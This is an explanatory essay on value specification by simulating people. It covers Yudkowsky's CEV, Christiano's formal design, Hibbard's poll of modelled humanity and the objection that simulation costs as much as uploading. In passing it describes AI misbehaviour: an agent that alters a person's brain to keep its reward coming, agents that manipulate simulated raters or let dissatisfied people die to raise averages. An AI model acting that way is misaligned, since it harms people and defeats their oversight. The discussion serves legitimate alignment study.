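# Could a powerful AI afford to simulate people accurately enough to learn their values?

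## What it means to specify values by simulating people

Value specification is the problem of stating what an artificial intelligence (AI) should aim at, so that pursuing the aim gives results people would endorse. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind a machine far more capable than any human, which could do a lot in pursuit of a badly stated aim before anyone stopped it. One family of proposals, which goes back to the early 2000s, would have the AI do whatever a certain person, or humanity as a whole, would choose after learning more and thinking for a long time, so that designers don't have to spell out the aim themselves. No living person can do all that thinking beforehand, so the proposals depend on models of people, and building and running those models takes resources.

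### Why not write the values down?

Listing human values would be simpler than simulating people to learn them, if anyone could complete the list. The philosopher William Frankena listed things worth having for their own sake, including life, consciousness and activity, health and strength, pleasures, happiness and contentment, and 25 more items. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, cites his list and describes it as certainly incomplete.

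Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explained with a little notation why gaps in the list matter so much. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome x a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose that human motivation were a sum of such functions, one for each drive:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

The number 245 is only illustrative, and Yudkowsky grants that human psychology does not really work by utility functions. Programmers who settle on ten moral principles give the machine, at best, rough copies of ten of the 245 terms, V₁ to V₁₀. These copies are slightly wrong. Worse, U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ are missing altogether, so a machine that maximizes the sum of the Vs will trade away any amount of them for a small gain in that sum. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that protects people from harm by sacrificing their liberty.

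Cruder mistakes are also possible. He suggested that an AI that learned its goal from the task of making humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Smiles usually accompany human happiness in ordinary life, but they stop doing so once a powerful system searches for the easiest way to produce them. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Even if U′ reasonably approximates the true function U, the world that maximizes U′ may look nothing like the world that maximizes U.

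*Superintelligence 14*, a post from an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), compares a nearly correct statement of human values to a phone number with one wrong digit, which is useless. The post adds that people disagree about how much such small errors matter. It also points out that the usual examples of failed goals only show what happens when a few people think briefly about the problem. A thousand researchers working for a decade might do much better, and nobody has proved that a satisfactory list of values is impossible.

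Lists also freeze the opinions of whoever writes them, and more effort would not fix that. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have had such a machine seek glorious deaths in battle if they had programmed it with their own values. People today have no guarantee that their own list would look better to their descendants.

### Naming a process in place of a goal

Bostrom calls the alternative indirect normativity, which means specifying an AI's goal by naming a process that would settle it, such as a person's long reflection, instead of stating the goal itself. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts this with "direct specification", which is the list approach. Another post from the reading group, *Superintelligence 21*, offers an everyday parallel. Someone who wants to help a friend but does not know what she needs already has a well-defined aim, and acts on a best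 guess while trying to find out more.

Suppose Ruth runs a bakery in a city centre, and the city council is considering a law that would ban private cars there. An AI has to determine whether she would approve. An AI with a direct specification would look in it for entries about cars, shops or clean air, and weigh them as its programmers had told it to. An AI with an indirect specification would treat Ruth's own considered judgment as the answer and try to work out what that judgment is.

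The approach is attractive politically as well as technically, because people with opposed moral views could accept the same design. Arbital's entry compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each will object to a machine with the other's figure built in, and neither will like the average, but they may still agree to build in the rules of evidence and let the machine find the figure. The comparison is generous, since physicists do share a method. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that philosophers have never agreed on the method of ethics either, so moving from values to methods only postpones the problem. This objection has force against any claim that the indirect approach is neutral, but less against the more modest claim that a process, unlike a fixed list of values, can correct some of its designers' mistakes.

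### Coherent extrapolated volition

The first well-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's own. He begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred decides on A, but in a sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want his volition. To extrapolate a volition is to work out what someone would choose under better conditions. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to everybody. The AI is to act on what humanity would want if people had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. Ruth, for example, may oppose the law because she believes it would stop her flour deliveries, and knowing more would correct this, since the draft exempts deliveries. Or she may oppose it because she dislikes the councillor who proposed it, and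 would be ashamed of that motive if she saw it clearly.

"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Nearly everyone might object to an AI that turned them into paperclips, to take Arbital's example, but no such agreement is likely on pizza toppings. Agreement also depends on how strong and clear the preferences are, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to keep track of "spread", the degree to which an extrapolation is unpredictable. Ruth might support or oppose the law depending on whom she happened to talk to, in which case the AI should output a range. If the uncertainty grew too large, the AI was to call a programmer or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

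Yudkowsky described CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure people would want in its place, and he said in the essay that parts of it were already obsolete. According to Arbital's later account, CEV is much too hard a target for anyone's first advanced AI. People have nevertheless kept returning to the idea, sometimes by accident. A commenter on a more recent post, *Alignment*, congratulated its author on reinventing a one-person version from scratch. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard gave the simulated people a more exact role.

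### From a rule of thumb to a brain

Yudkowsky left open what sort of model the AI would use. He wrote that the knowledge that goes into an extrapolation might include a complete readout of the person's brain state, or it might be an approximate model of the mind. Most of the argument about how much computation the AI would need depends on which of these it uses.

The simplest model of Ruth is a single rule, that shopkeepers oppose restrictions on cars. A pollster would add her age, her district and how she voted last time. With a few days of interviews and a box of her letters, a modeller might notice that she resents rules made without consultation but quickly accepts them when they work. These are all coarse models, which predict some of a person's judgements without reproducing the brain processes behind them. An emulation, or upload, is a much more detailed program that reproduces a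 particular brain's processing closely enough to behave as that person would in new situations. An emulation of Ruth might track her individual neurons and the connections between them. The most detailed simulation would follow every molecule in her head, which may be far more detail than anybody needs.

Fidelity is how closely a model's answers match those the person would give, including in situations never observed. More detail doesn't guarantee it. The one-line rule may happen to be right about Ruth and the cars, while a molecule-level simulation that started from a botched scan could be wrong about everything. Unobserved situations matter most here because proposals like CEV mainly concern what Ruth would think after a year of reading about air pollution, or after fifty years of growing wiser, rather than what she would tell a pollster tomorrow. No one has data on what she would think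 under those conditions.

When readers asked Yudkowsky how detailed the modelling had to be, his answers varied widely. He had pictured a model of each individual mind, as detailed as the extrapolation required. He then allowed that many of the fine details might only add to the spread of possible results, and that "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might be enough for a few emergency measures. Part of his reason was that CEV concerns a population. A forecast could give 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would, on full reflection, support a proposition, yet be of little help in predicting whether a particular person would. His suggestion that coarse modelling might be enough is an untested guess, and it does not apply to designs that rely on a single person.

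Choosing what to leave out of a simulated person is also partly a moral decision. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people reason worse and are less charitable, which suggests leaving hunger out, but the capacity to go hungry is also part of what makes people sympathize with others. A modeller who drops Ruth's bad knees as irrelevant to traffic law has already taken a view on what ought to count.

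### Three jobs under one name

"Simulating Ruth" can refer to several separate jobs. One is obtaining the model, which happens once and might involve interviewing her, or scanning her brain and turning the scan into a working program. Another is running the model, which means presenting the modelled Ruth with the draft law and letting her think for as long as the proposal requires. Running time is usually measured in subjective years. A subjective year is one year of experience or thought for the simulated person, however long the computer takes to produce it. An afternoon's thought about parking and a thousand subjective years of moral philosophy need the same model, but the second needs far more computing.

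The remaining job is to run the model again for every plan the AI considers. If the council's draft law contains twenty clauses that could each be kept or struck out, there are 2²⁰ possible laws, a little over a million, and an AI that consulted the modelled Ruth separately on each would need that many runs. Proposals differ in how many runs they require. CEV looks closer to one enormous run, whose output is a better procedure. An "approval-directed" agent, a different idea of Christiano's that *Superintelligence 21* quotes, picks each action by the rating a human overseer would give it after considering it at length, so it needs a new rating for every candidate action. But Christiano tells the agent to *estimate* the rating, and it could do that without simulating anyone.

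### Defining a result and computing it

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains the appeal of Christiano's 2012 design using the example of n, the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is short and picks out exactly one number. The bound has roughly 4 × 10²⁹ digits, and no known method could compute n exactly, or even tell whether it is odd or even. Still, the prime number theorem gives its size to within about one part in 10³⁰.

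A simulated person can define a goal in the same way. Once the designers have fixed a program that simulates Ruth, its starting state and how long she has to think, "the verdict this program would reach" picks out one answer, even if no computer ever runs the program. The defining computation is the simulation or program whose output the designers declare to be the AI's goal. LessWrong's *Normative extrapolated volition* applies this idea to moral philosophy by treating "What is right?" as a question about the result of a certain logical function.

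The designers could instruct the AI to carry out the process and adopt whatever it produces, or to pursue whatever the process *would* produce. A commenter on *Superintelligence 14*, who credits the point to a footnote of Bostrom's, prefers the second instruction. It gives the AI a reason to run the simulation only if that is a good way to learn the answer. The AI would also be free to look for a method that treats the simulated people decently, if they turn out to matter morally. An AI instructed to run the process would not have that freedom and would have to run it however much computation that took.

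The remaining question is whether a powerful AI would have the resources to simulate people accurately enough to learn their values, and whether it would need to. An AI that is to act on Ruth's considered verdict, or humanity's, has to find out what that verdict is. The possible methods range from guesses that take almost no resources to emulations that may take more than the AI has. According to one objection, any simulation that is good enough takes as many resources as uploading the people concerned, so the AI either can't carry out its instructions or, if the people have already been uploaded, no longer needs those instructions.

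## Two designs that ask simulated people what they want

It is hard to judge whether a simulation would need too much computation unless the proposal specifies whom to simulate and for how long. Two early designs are specific enough to check. One relies on a single simulated person with a great deal of time, and the other on brief answers from everyone alive.

### One person and an unlimited computer

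Christiano published his formalization in April 2012. He thought it was the first exact statement of a goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a summary he posted on the forum LessWrong, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal at least lets people raise precise objections.

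The design starts with measurements of a real person. Suppose Ruth volunteers, and technicians record her brain in as much detail as their scanners allow. The definition picks out the simplest program that matches the data, where "simplest" means roughly the shortest to write down. Nobody has to understand the recording or build a working copy of Ruth from it. A program that only listed the measurements would match them perfectly, but it would be very long and would stop where the recording stops. If the recording is long enough, a program that reproduces how Ruth's brain works should be shorter, because the same regularities produce all of the data. That program also continues past the end of the recording, so it can respond to things that never happened to her.

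Nobody could find this program by trying every candidate. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of exactly 1,000 bits, or about 10³⁰¹, and a program that behaves like Ruth would surely need far more than 1,000 bits. The winning program also might not simulate Ruth faithfully. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already warned about attempts to specify people mathematically. An outside agent with power over an experiment's surroundings could control the results without anyone inside noticing, and a simulated agent might realize it was being studied and change its output accordingly. He thought a different measure of simplicity might fix one or another of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

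The next part of the definition gives the simulated Ruth a computer with no limit on its speed or memory. Such a machine is easy to specify, though impossible to build. According to Christiano, the definition could use the textbook description of a Turing machine (an idealized computer with an endless tape) or a formal description of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory. Ruth could type in a calculation that would take a real computer a billion years and read off the result.

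Christiano expected that anyone there would early on make a pleasant place to work and create some company, which might consist of copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of whole worlds like Earth. A mistyped command could send the computer into an endless loop and hang the entire process. To prevent this, Christiano would at first let her run only programs that finish within, say, a million years. This limit can't be permanent, because he eventually wants her to be able to run programs of any length.

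When Ruth and her companions have thought for as long as they want to, they hand back an answer, which settles the AI's goal. *Superintelligence 21*, summarizing Bostrom's account of the design, describes the answer as the person's report of his value function. In the discussion on LessWrong, Christiano instead describes people handing back a single number, which the AI tries to make high. A fixed calculation has only one result, but that result can still depend on what the AI does, because people with an unlimited computer can simulate the AI, watch it and choose the number accordingly. The AI then has a reason to do whatever they would reward, which might include replacing itself with a completely different kind of agent.

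No physical computer could carry out this definition, and Christiano never meant one to. The search through programs is infeasible even before Ruth starts thinking, and the machine she thinks with cannot exist. One critic in the LessWrong thread missed Christiano's intent and compared the plan to fighting global warming by first building a city on the moon devoted to the problem. Another participant replied that the AI could begin reasoning about the program's output on weak hardware, without running the program. An emulation may still require so much computation that the AI can't learn enough about that output to act on it.

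Readers of *formalizing value extrapolation* worried more about what would happen to Ruth. Someone shut in a box to settle a moral question might become resentful, fall ill after ten years and give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that she could use her unlimited computer to make her life pleasant. This raised the opposite worry, that with complete control over her surroundings she might pursue pleasure and put off the work indefinitely. Another reader thought it was far too hard for one person to found a productive society of uploads while keeping everyone's values intact. Christiano also pointed out that she would soon realize she was in a hypothetical situation, which might change her views on how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

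*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that the design replaces the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the simulation, which nobody has any intuitions about. Its author grants that the simulated person's moral views may eventually settle. If Ruth's verdict after a century is also her verdict after a million years, an AI has a fairly stable thing to predict. If her verdict keeps changing, the exact stopping time matters, and a rough forecast of her thinking would be of little use.

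### A poll of modelled humanity

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, begins with the problem that an AI needs to be powerful to learn human values accurately, but a powerful AI is dangerous until it has learned them. He proposes building two agents, one to learn and another to act.

The learning agent observes people and their surroundings and looks for the model that best explains its observations. It takes no actions, so it cannot harm anyone while it is still ignorant. But a good model must also include how people respond to an AI, which observation alone would not show, so Hibbard adds many surrogate agents that each talk to a single person. The surrogates do not communicate with one another, so none learns enough about society to manipulate it. The designers decide how long the observation lasts and how much computing power the learning agent gets.

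The acting agent then takes over the finished model, which includes a modelled version of every person. When it considers a possible future, it asks each of them to rate that future from 0 to 1, in ordinary language. Parents or guardians answer for young children. Hibbard's equation (7.7) turns one person's possible answers into a rating:

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z′) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

Here d is a person, and z′ is one possible complete history of the world up to some future moment. In that history, h_d(z′) is what the person has experienced, and u_d(z′) represents the values they have by then. The model is probabilistic, so the same question can lead to different answers. Each z″ is one way the conversation might go in which the person answers within a reasonable time. Its probability is P(z″ | z′), and w(z″) is the answer. Both sums run over all such conversations.

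Suppose the modelled Ruth is asked to rate a future in which the ban on cars has passed. There is a 0.4 probability that she is in a good mood and answers 0.9, a 0.4 probability that she has just argued with a supplier and answers 0.5, and a 0.2 probability that she never gives a number. The top of the fraction is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56. The bottom is 0.8, the probability that she answers at all. Her rating is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, the average of her possible answers weighted by their probabilities.

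Equation (7.8) then averages over everybody:

u_q(h′, z′) = Σ u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) / |D|

The sum runs over all people d in the set D, |D| is the number of people in the set, q is the learned model, and h′ is the record of what the AI has done and observed. If D contains only Ruth, who rates the future 0.7, a delivery driver, who rates it 0.2, and a neighbour with asthma, who rates it 0.9, the result is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6. Each person adds between 0 and 1 to the sum, a limit Hibbard compares to the principle of one person, one vote. He later changes the formula so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount.

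Another sum covers what the AI can't observe. Its cameras might show the same quiet street whether the bakery is thriving or about to close, so several different courses of the world, z′, fit the same record, h′. The AI works out the average rating for each course, weights it by that course's probability, and adds the results. It has to do this for the futures that could follow from every available action, and then it chooses the action with the highest expected rating.

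### Ratings from people as they are now

As it stands, equation (7.7) has a loophole, because it uses the values Ruth has in the future under consideration, and an AI can influence those. The AI could get high ratings by improving the city or by altering Ruth until she liked anything. Hibbard illustrates this with a drawing of an AI that earns its reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that the reward keeps coming whether or not it helps him. He admits that his 2001 proposal to train AI on happy faces, voices and gestures had the same loophole.

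In section 7.3 he closes the loophole by taking the ratings from people as they are now. The acting agent uses two copies of the model, one stopped at the present and the other at the future moment, and connects them so that the modelled Ruth of today can choose where to go in the future street, look and listen, and then give her rating. An AI that tampered with the future Ruth would gain nothing, because the Ruth of today would see the result and might well be horrified. Hibbard concedes that seeing a future is less accurate than living in it, but he thinks people would still generally give catastrophes low ratings.

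The list of raters needs similar protection. The set D contains the people who exist when the agent starts work, because otherwise the agent could raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. When the model predicts that someone will be dead, that person's rating counts as 0. If the agent dropped the dead from the average, it could raise the average by letting the most dissatisfied people die.

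But people's values change, and Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving outdated ones. He therefore has the agent learn a new model and redefine its goal periodically, perhaps at every step. This reopens the loophole somewhat, because the people who supply the next ratings will have lived with the AI in the meantime.

Christiano's design faces a similar danger. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* feared that the AI might influence the simulated people through their own reasoning about it and get them to choose a goal that was easy to achieve. Another replied that the simulation should take no input from the AI and deliver its result blindly. That works if the people inside avoid the AI, but Christiano wanted them to be free to simulate it when choosing the number.

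### How much computing Hibbard's poll needs

Hibbard says in section 7.7 that nobody could compute his equations exactly with the resources available in this universe. In the city council example, the twenty optional clauses allow about a million different laws. With eight billion people, one conversation per person per law comes to roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ conversations. At half an hour each, they would take about 480 billion subjective years. That is only a small part of the calculation, because it covers just one way the world could go under each law and one way each conversation could go.

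His first remedy is Monte Carlo sampling, which means estimating a sum from a random selection of its terms. The AI could pick a person, a course of the world and a conversation at random, note the rating, and repeat this 10,000 times. Since every rating lies between 0 and 1, the average would typically be off by no more than 0.005, whether the population is a million or eight billion. The million laws would then take about 600,000 subjective years instead of 480 billion. But sampling can easily miss a rare disaster. If a law leads to catastrophe in one case out of a million, 10,000 samples will probably not include that case.

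Sampling reduces the number of conversations but not the computation each one takes. To reduce that, Hibbard also proposes dividing the model of the world into modules, so that a conversation with Ruth would need only the part that covers communication with her. He gives no figures for how much computation that part would take, and he does not say whether it would have to contain anything like her neurons. Learning the model in the first place also takes computation. According to his chapter 8, the resources needed to compute the model exactly grow exponentially with the length of the record it has to explain, so the agent would have to approximate here as well.

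In section 7.8 he explains that the AI should consult modelled people even when real ones are available, because there would be far too many possible futures for real voters to rate. He expects the models to be good enough because long-married couples learn to predict each other's tastes and finish each other's sentences, and an AI more capable than any human should manage at least as well after observing someone for long enough. The comparison bears on how much computation the AI would need, since a husband predicts his wife using a coarse model built from years of conversation, not an emulation of her brain. But couples practise on familiar things like dinners, holidays and relatives, so their success is weak evidence that an AI could predict how Ruth would rate a world unlike any she has known, and the acting agent would be considering many such worlds.

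### Why not read the values off the simulation?

Both designs involve interviewing the simulated person. With an accurate enough simulation, the AI could instead watch what the simulated Ruth does in thousands of situations and try to work out what she wants. Computer scientists use the term inverse reinforcement learning for the general method of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a basic difficulty with this. People make mistakes, and they make them in systematic ways, so their behaviour depends on how they reason as well as on what they value. The paper represents a person's values by a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p stands for the person's reasoning, biases included, and turns a reward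 function into behaviour. The behaviour itself is a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. An explanation of the person is a pair of values and reasoning that produces the right behaviour:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour, π. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. This holds because one possible planner ignores the reward function it receives and produces π regardless.

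For example, Ruth resolves every morning to stop eating leftover cake, but she eats it every evening. At least four explanations fit her behaviour.

| What Ruth values | How she reasons | What an AI serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Her health | Sensibly in the morning, but she gives in to temptation at night | Remove the cake before closing time |
| Making resolutions in the morning and eating cake at night, each for its own sake | Perfectly: she always picks the action with the highest score | Leave the cake where it is |
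| Avoiding both resolutions and cake | Perversely: she always picks the action with the lowest score | Stop her from doing either |
| Nothing at all | She would act the same way whatever she valued | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |

Most people would readily choose the first row. The last three look contrived, and Armstrong and Mindermann call such explanations degenerate. Occam's razor, the usual scientific rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A program for Ruth's behaviour needs only a few extra instructions to describe any of the degenerate explanations, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The sensible explanation is longer because it has to spell out her particular weaknesses. It also has an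 equally serious rival, in which she values the exact opposite of health and her reasoning inverts everything. The rival is about the same length because its program differs only by two flipped signs.

These results about simplicity are only partly formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would not happen in any reasonable language, though researchers have no agreed definition of "reasonable".

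Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows Ruth's policy completely and can predict everything she will do, so their argument does not depend on ignorance about her. Christiano's simplest program, if it worked, would provide this knowledge. Simplicity may help identify a program that behaves like Ruth without helping to distinguish which of that program's tendencies are values and which are mistakes. Even a perfect simulation of Ruth would not show what she values, so more computing power might improve the AI's predictions of her but would not settle how to interpret them.

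According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the solution is to add a normative assumption, a claim about people's values or reasoning that observation can't establish. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Christiano and Hibbard had each made one several years before the paper appeared. In Christiano's design, whatever Ruth hands back at the end is by definition the AI's goal, and in Hibbard's, the number she gives is by definition her rating. The AI only has to find out what she would answer, not decide whether she really wants the cake. Hibbard also had a practical reason for asking the simulated person. Nobody knows how to explain someone's behaviour by looking inside a learned model of them, but talking to the model doesn't require that understanding.

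An answer is still a piece of behaviour, and people's answers can be wrong about their own values. Hibbard reports experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had not chosen, and many of the men happily explained why they preferred it. He cites this as evidence that people cannot write down their own values accurately, but it is also a reason to doubt the ratings that his modelled people would give. He hopes that averaging over many people will remove such inconsistencies, but it would remove only random ones, not errors that nearly everyone makes. Christiano relies on long reflection to correct such errors, which is a large part of why his simulated person needs so much time.

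The two designs therefore have very different computing requirements. Later proposals change these requirements. For instance, *Humans consulting HCH* describes versions of its ideal process that a real system could carry out.

| | Christiano's design | Hibbard's design |
|---|---|---|
| How many people | One recorded person, who may create copies and other people inside the simulation | Everyone alive when the acting agent starts work |
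| For how long | As long as they like, with no fixed limit | One conversation each, including a look around the future in question |
| How often | Once, and only as a definition that the AI reasons about | For every person and every possible future, and again whenever the agent relearns people's values |
| What comes out | A single number that the AI tries to make high | An average rating between 0 and 1 for each possible future |
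| Computing power | An imaginary computer without limits | More than the universe offers for an exact answer, so the AI uses samples and partial models |

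## The objection that simulation costs as much as uploading

Christiano and Hibbard both define an AI's goal in terms of the answers modelled people would give, so the AI has to find out those answers. The objection is that it can't do this without emulating the people, and that it will have to act long before it can emulate anyone. Different writers have argued for different parts of this objection.

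1. The AI's goal depends on what people would conclude in situations where nobody has observed them.
2. Only a model that reproduces their thinking gets those conclusions right.
3. Such a model is an emulation in all but name.
4. Emulation is out of reach when the AI must first act well.
5. So the AI cannot learn its goal in time.

Premise 1 follows from the proposals, since nobody has watched Ruth decide about the ban on cars after learning everything relevant to it. The premise would not apply to a proposal that needed only her opinion next Tuesday, but that proposal would also keep her mistakes.

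The case for premise 2 is that past choices don't show how someone will respond to an argument she has never heard. Ruth may have complained about every traffic scheme for twenty years and still change her mind when she reads about childhood asthma. A model that reasons as she does would predict this change, which a model that only extrapolates from her past complaints would miss. But "right" is ambiguous in this premise. If it means exactly right in every case, the premise is plausible, but the argument then shows only that the AI can't learn its goal exactly. To show that the AI can't learn enough to act well, the premise must also rule out approximately right models that need less computation, which is much harder to defend.

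*Sideloading*, a post about modelling a person by giving a language model a very long description of them, supports premise 3. It claims that, in theory, all ways of modelling a person must converge on models that behave alike. But programs that behave alike can need enormously different amounts of computation. For example, one program might sum the whole numbers from 1 to a million with 999,999 additions, while another gets the same answer by multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the result. An objection about computing power therefore also depends on the claim that human thinking has no comparable shortcut, and nobody has shown whether one exists.

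Premise 4 is a prediction about which technology comes first, so it could be false even if emulation takes a lot of resources. The premise also depends on how much an early AI has to get right. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to call a programmer or shut down when its uncertainty grew too large, and an AI with a rule like that might do very little until it could run better models.

Each step is open to a different reply.

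| Step | Reply | What the reply has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Give the first AI a narrower aim that stays close to judgements people have already made | That the narrower aim is safe enough |
| Premise 2 | Coarse models are accurate enough | That they stay accurate far from the situations they learned from |
| Premise 3 | A different program could reach the same conclusions with less computing | That human thinking has such a shortcut |
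| Premise 4 | The AI could act cautiously at first and build emulations later | That it can recognize a cautious action before it knows its goal |
| From the premises to 5 | The AI can estimate what a simulation would conclude without running it | That the estimates are good enough to act on |

### If the designers could already emulate people

If emulation will soon be practical, the indirect definition would no longer be unusable, but it would seem unnecessary. A project that can emulate people could have the emulations work on AI safety. One emulated researcher who ran a hundred times faster than a living one would do a century's work in a year. The project would then have no need to build an AI whose goal refers to what simulated researchers *would* say, because it could ask them.

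*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue, discusses a plan of this kind from a researcher who goes by davidad. Its organizer compares the plan to OpenAI's proposal to build an automated alignment researcher, but people might have better grounds to trust an upload, which began as a human, than a language model.

However, the dilemma assumes that the designers and their AI become able to emulate people at the same time. Designers have to write the AI's goal before they switch it on, and the AI may learn to emulate people years later. The goal they wrote would then determine how it uses that ability. The dilemma is strongest against a project that could wait for uploads before building its AI.

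Even a project with uploads might need a way to specify values. Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) argues for relying on emulations, and several commenters saw dangers in that. One pointed out that a perfect upload of a ruthless person would also be ruthless. Wyeth answered that the first group should have more than ten members, so that they could band together against the bad ones. Another commenter expected a fast copy of himself to drift from his values, as he had drifted from those he held ten years earlier. Drift is just as much a problem for Christiano's design, in which the simulated Ruth may think for thousands of years before she answers.

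Competition is a separate worry. A commenter imagined one company that used only uploads and a rival that built new minds from scratch, with a working memory of a million items instead of the human seven or so. The rival would probably win unless the law stopped it. If so, people who had emulations would still be under pressure to build other kinds of AI, and would have to give those systems goals.

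### Porter's charge that the hard steps are missing

Mitchell Porter, the critic who compared Christiano's design to building a city on the moon, set out his complaint at greater length in a 2012 LessWrong post. He thought CEV was a brilliant idea and read it as a research programme. Researchers would use neuroscience to find out how humans make choices. They would then work out how to improve the human decision procedure by its own standards, a conceptual problem in decision theory, and build an AI that took the result as its values. Porter complained that people interested in CEV instead kept talking about simulated humans who would do all this for them. He thought Christiano had formalized a safe way to outsource the work but left the work itself completely unspecified.

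In the discussion below the post, Porter wrote the plan out as a line of mock code. One function, makeCausalModel, turns a researcher into a working model of that researcher. Another, askAgentToSolveThisProblem, gives the model the problem of designing a friendly AI. Each function is an unsolved problem. The first has to do what a brain emulation does, and the second relies on the model to solve the problem that the living researcher could not. Porter also expected, as premise 4 states, that nonhuman AI would most likely exist by the time anyone had the hardware and the neuroscience to emulate a whole human brain.

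By then another participant had suggested to Porter that nobody would need to upload anyone, because the uploaded researchers might exist only in the definition of the AI's goal. Porter replied that if the designers told an AI to do whatever the researchers would advise after 500 subjective years in a simulation, its diagnostics would sooner or later report that it needed a computer 10⁹ times more powerful, which the designers could have worked out for themselves.

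Porter invented the figure as an example, but a shortfall that large would make the simulation hopeless for any AI. If an emulation ran a billion times slower than a living brain, one second of thought would take about 32 years, and 500 subjective years would take 500 billion years. About thirty doublings of computing power would close the gap, so whether the simulation is feasible depends largely on how long the AI can wait. Another participant replied that a probabilistic answer would be enough and would need far less computing.

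The same participant made a point that Porter's charge doesn't address. He wrote that he would gladly work on values directly if that were more promising, but that so far he saw a workable approach only to delegating the work. Leaving the hard steps to someone with more time is reasonable when nobody knows how to do them, provided that the delegation is feasible.

### Does studying human decisions directly cost less?

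Porter illustrated his alternative with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. To build an AI friendly to these worms, researchers would first look for the worm's decision procedure, or whatever it has in place of values, and then decide how to combine the interests of many worms. Humans are far more complicated and raise new issues, but Porter saw no reason to take a fundamentally different approach. He expected the study of machine ethics and the neuroscience of morality to grow together until living people had worked out what an AI should value.

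The worm is a less encouraging example than Porter intended. According to the title of an October 2021 post listed in *Whole brain emulation*, an index of posts on the subject, there had been no progress on emulating *C. elegans* in ten years. Porter wanted to understand the worm rather than copy it, but both projects have to deal with the same nervous system.

Whether Porter's route saves work depends on whether people can copy a brain without understanding it. Steven Byrnes doubts that they can in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, and contrasts his opinion with one he associates with davidad and the economist Robin Hanson. If Byrnes is right, anyone who wants emulations must first do much of the neuroscience in Porter's programme, so the programme takes no more work than emulation and might make the rest of that work unnecessary. If he is wrong,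 a good enough scanner might produce working copies of people before neuroscientists understood how people decide, and Porter's route would be slower. Either way, Porter's first step replaces computing with years of human research.

Some of the computing would remain, because knowing the procedure by which Ruth makes decisions is not enough to know what she would decide after revising that procedure by its own standards. In the earlier exchange about the city on the moon, Porter himself allowed for "some big final calculation" that starts from the genetic, neural and cultural make-up of human beings. That calculation could be much smaller than a simulation of eight billion people if most of what matters is common to the species, but Porter gave no reason to expect that it is. Ruth's opinion of the ban also depends on her flour deliveries, her neighbour's asthma and her quarrel with a councillor.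 The more such details matter, the closer the calculation comes to the emulations Porter wanted to avoid.

His method also needs someone to decide which of Ruth's mental processes are standards and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no one can work this out from behaviour alone. Brain recordings contain more information than behaviour does, but the processes they record aren't labelled as standards or mistakes, so Porter's researchers would have to make a normative assumption of their own.

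Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) surveyed some of the research that a programme like Porter's would use, including moral psychology and neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices. It concluded that human values are complex and difficult to specify, and recommended ideal preference theories, which define a person's values by what that person would want under better conditions. Porter's own second step is a similar idealization, so he differs from Christiano mainly over who should carry it out. Living researchers can do it without the computation needed to run simulated people, but they may still miss the deadline in premise 4. Porter compared the task to one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and thought it might take several disciplines a generation.

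### Upload necessity

In a September 2025 post, Wyeth accepts much of the objection's reasoning but draws the opposite practical conclusion. He is confident in only one case that a more capable agent could share a person's aims. If technicians scanned Ruth's brain and ran the copy faster, the copy would be more capable than Ruth and would still care about nearly everything she cares about. He suspects that this is essentially the only way to get such an agent. He gives a stronger and a weaker version of upload necessity, the claim that an AI aligned to a person must contain, explicitly or in effect, an emulation of that person.

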